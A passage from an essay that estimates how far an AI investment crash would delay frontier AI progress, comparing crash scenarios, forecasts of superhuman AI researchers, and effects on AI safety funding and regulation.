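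In the first case, share prices halve but companies keep most of their plans. Lenders charge more interest, which makes compute 8% more expensive, the same rise Anthropic would face if it lost its backstop from Broadcom. Labs also cut their budgets by 10%. In the second case, spending stays flat for two years and then grows at the old rate. In the third, some labs fail and spending on frontier AI halves, as American telecoms investment did after 2000. AI spending stays at that level for three years before growth resumes.

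The third case combines a budget cut with a freeze, so the two delays add up. If algorithms keep improving 3× a year:

delay in years = (ln(2) + 3 × ln(3.5)) / ln(3.5 × 1.49 × 3) = 1.6

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify limits on AI, provides a check using a different kind of model. The model follows AI from the point where it can replace a company's programmers to the point where it outperforms top experts in every field. The pace of progress depends on how much the AI helps with research, multiplied by the square root of the compute used for research, so a lab with four times as much compute progresses only twice as fast. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. The period lasts about 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. The last column of the table shows how long the period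 would last if each crash hit at its start.

| Crash | Delay if algorithms still improve 3× a year | Delay if algorithms depend entirely on compute | Time from replacing programmers to outperforming top experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18 months |
| Share prices alone | 3–4 weeks | 6 weeks | 19 months |
| Two years of flat spending | 11 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| Spending halves, then stays flat for three years | 19 months | 32 months | 33 months |

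The first column is probably too low for the two larger crashes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that introduced time horizons, predicts that labs would make up for part of a compute shortage by investing more in algorithms. That makes sense if chips are scarce, but in a crash labs would also have less money for researchers.

The delay in the third case could be shorter or longer than the table shows. If the leading lab took over a failed lab's chips, its delay would shrink by two to four months. But investors might be more careful after heavy losses. If spending then doubled each year instead of growing 3.5×, each further year would add two to four months to the delay.

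Data centres already under construction would postpone these delays. This is less certain in the third case than in the second, because lenders might stop funding half-built sites.

A small crash could make a large one less likely. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that in October 2026 investors still believed in AI but were already "pulling back funding". A Wall Street veteran quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance could* (Ma, 2026) called such constraints healthy for the boom because they could make it last longer. This is plausible, since companies that build less have less to lose if demand disappoints.

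### Would the crash come too late?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research before a crash could have much effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such AI researchers would rather lose all of its human researchers than replace the AIs with the best humans in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

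Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check the estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

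Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. One of their simpler methods extends the recent trend in a straight line and gives July or September 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Others give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. This doesn't rule out a crash, which wouldn't be deliberate, but the simple methods don't account for one because they all continue recent trends.

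A crash would take time to affect compute, because most of the large data centres opening in 2027 are already under construction. To delay AI in 2027 by much, a crash would probably have had to start in 2025 or early 2026. A spending freeze on 1 January 2027 that did affect compute immediately would delay a superhuman AI researcher from the end of September 2027 to around May 2028 if algorithms kept improving 3× a year, or to spring 2029 if their improvement depended entirely on compute.

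A crash matters more if the forecast dates are too early. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. That would leave time for a two-year freeze to have its full effect. Tadepalli also doubts the 2027 date, partly because an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still have to collect data from other fields before it could outperform experts in them.

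Forecasters often revise their timelines by as much as a crash would delay AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He made this change of about a year and a half in three months, and it is as large as the longest estimate of the delay from two years of flat spending.

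### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

If overall progress is now 1.7 times as fast as in the past, and all of the extra speed comes from better algorithms, then algorithms would be improving about 20× a year instead of 3×. Two years of flat spending would then delay capability by about six months instead of eleven.

But this assumes that AI researchers work just as well when compute is short, which is unlikely. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which better software comes from labour and from compute for experiments:

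software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a lab halves its research compute but keeps the same labour, software progress falls by 27%. *Agreements Have a Clock* scales progress with the square root of compute, which gives 29%. If AI does all the work and runs on the same chips, labour halves too, and software progress falls by 50%. A compute cut would therefore slow software progress more at a lab that has replaced its people with AI than at one that still relies on humans.

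Tadepalli also thinks AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. He suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments as they became more productive, which a lab has good reason to do. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not more compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a crash would undo much of the recent acceleration.

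OpenAI's researchers seem to value compute highly. In a survey that Tadepalli cites, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, so losing that much compute would be about as bad for them as going back to that model.

A crash would matter much less if AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed number of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this moderately more likely after the METR study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that simply extending the recent acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. But the evidence comes mainly from one lab over a few months when its compute was growing fast, so it can't show how AI research would go without that growth.

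### A cause or a symptom?

A crash can slow AI progress, but it can also happen because progress has already slowed. An estimate of how much later AI will arrive after a crash therefore combines the delay the crash causes with any earlier slowdown it is evidence of.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress is about to stall, which would delay a milestone by five years. She also thinks a crash is four times as likely if a stall is coming as if it isn't. After a crash, her estimated chance of a stall rises to 31%, and her expected date moves back by about a year, even though the crash didn't cause any of the delay. This may explain why Todd would add a couple of years after a 50% fall in share prices, while the formulas give a few weeks. He treats the crash partly as evidence about AI, and he also allows for the chance that investment would fall.

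A crash would be strong evidence about AI if several new models had disappointed customers first, but weak evidence if bond markets set it off, as Sharma expects. A price war could also cause a crash while AI kept improving.

The order of events would help show whether a crash caused a slowdown in AI progress or was a symptom of one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, puts recent progress at about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If scores kept rising at that rate after companies had cut their budgets, and growth slowed only a year or two later, the crash would be the likely cause. If growth slowed before the cuts, the crash would be a symptom of the slowdown.

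A slowdown in AI and a crash could follow each other closely, though. According to the same update, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If that link holds, weaker models would soon lead to weaker sales, and investors might react within a quarter or two. Their reaction would slow AI further, so the crash could be both a result of the slowdown and a cause of it.

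### Money and rules for AI safety

Todd worried less about the delay than about what a crash would do to people who work on AI safety. Much of their funding comes from donors who own shares in AI companies, and these donors' other investments would probably fall at the same time. He thought the donors' wealth might halve, but he expected a milder funding shortage than in 2023, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost one of its largest donors.

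The risk has probably grown since 2024. Some of the donors Todd had in mind owned part of Anthropic, which has become one of the most valuable companies in the world. A lot of charitable money now depends on its success. In one quarter, Anthropic set aside $2 billion to match its employees' donations, although not all of the money will go to AI safety.

Some donors deliberately keep AI shares because they expect to have the most money when AI is advancing fastest, and less when there is more time to prepare. This works reasonably well if a crash slows AI down. If only share prices fall, safety groups could lose half their funding and get only a few more weeks to prepare.

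Safety research inside the labs would be at risk too, because it competes for compute with paying customers and work on better models. In Yitz's story, the leading company releases a model months early to reassure its investors, and the model is less safe than the public had come to expect.

Todd expected a crash to make new AI laws harder to pass for some years, because people who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble. Yitz is more hopeful and ends the story with a chance for the United States and China to limit chip production by treaty. A slowdown would give negotiators more time but make the problem seem less urgent.

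Past crashes led to new laws, mostly about finance. Congress tightened accounting rules in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and bank regulation in 2010. After an AI crash, lawmakers would probably start with loans and vendor backstops, where voters had lost money, rather than the dangers of the models. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A crash would be a poor substitute, because the richest companies could continue development and any pause it caused would end as soon as investors returned.
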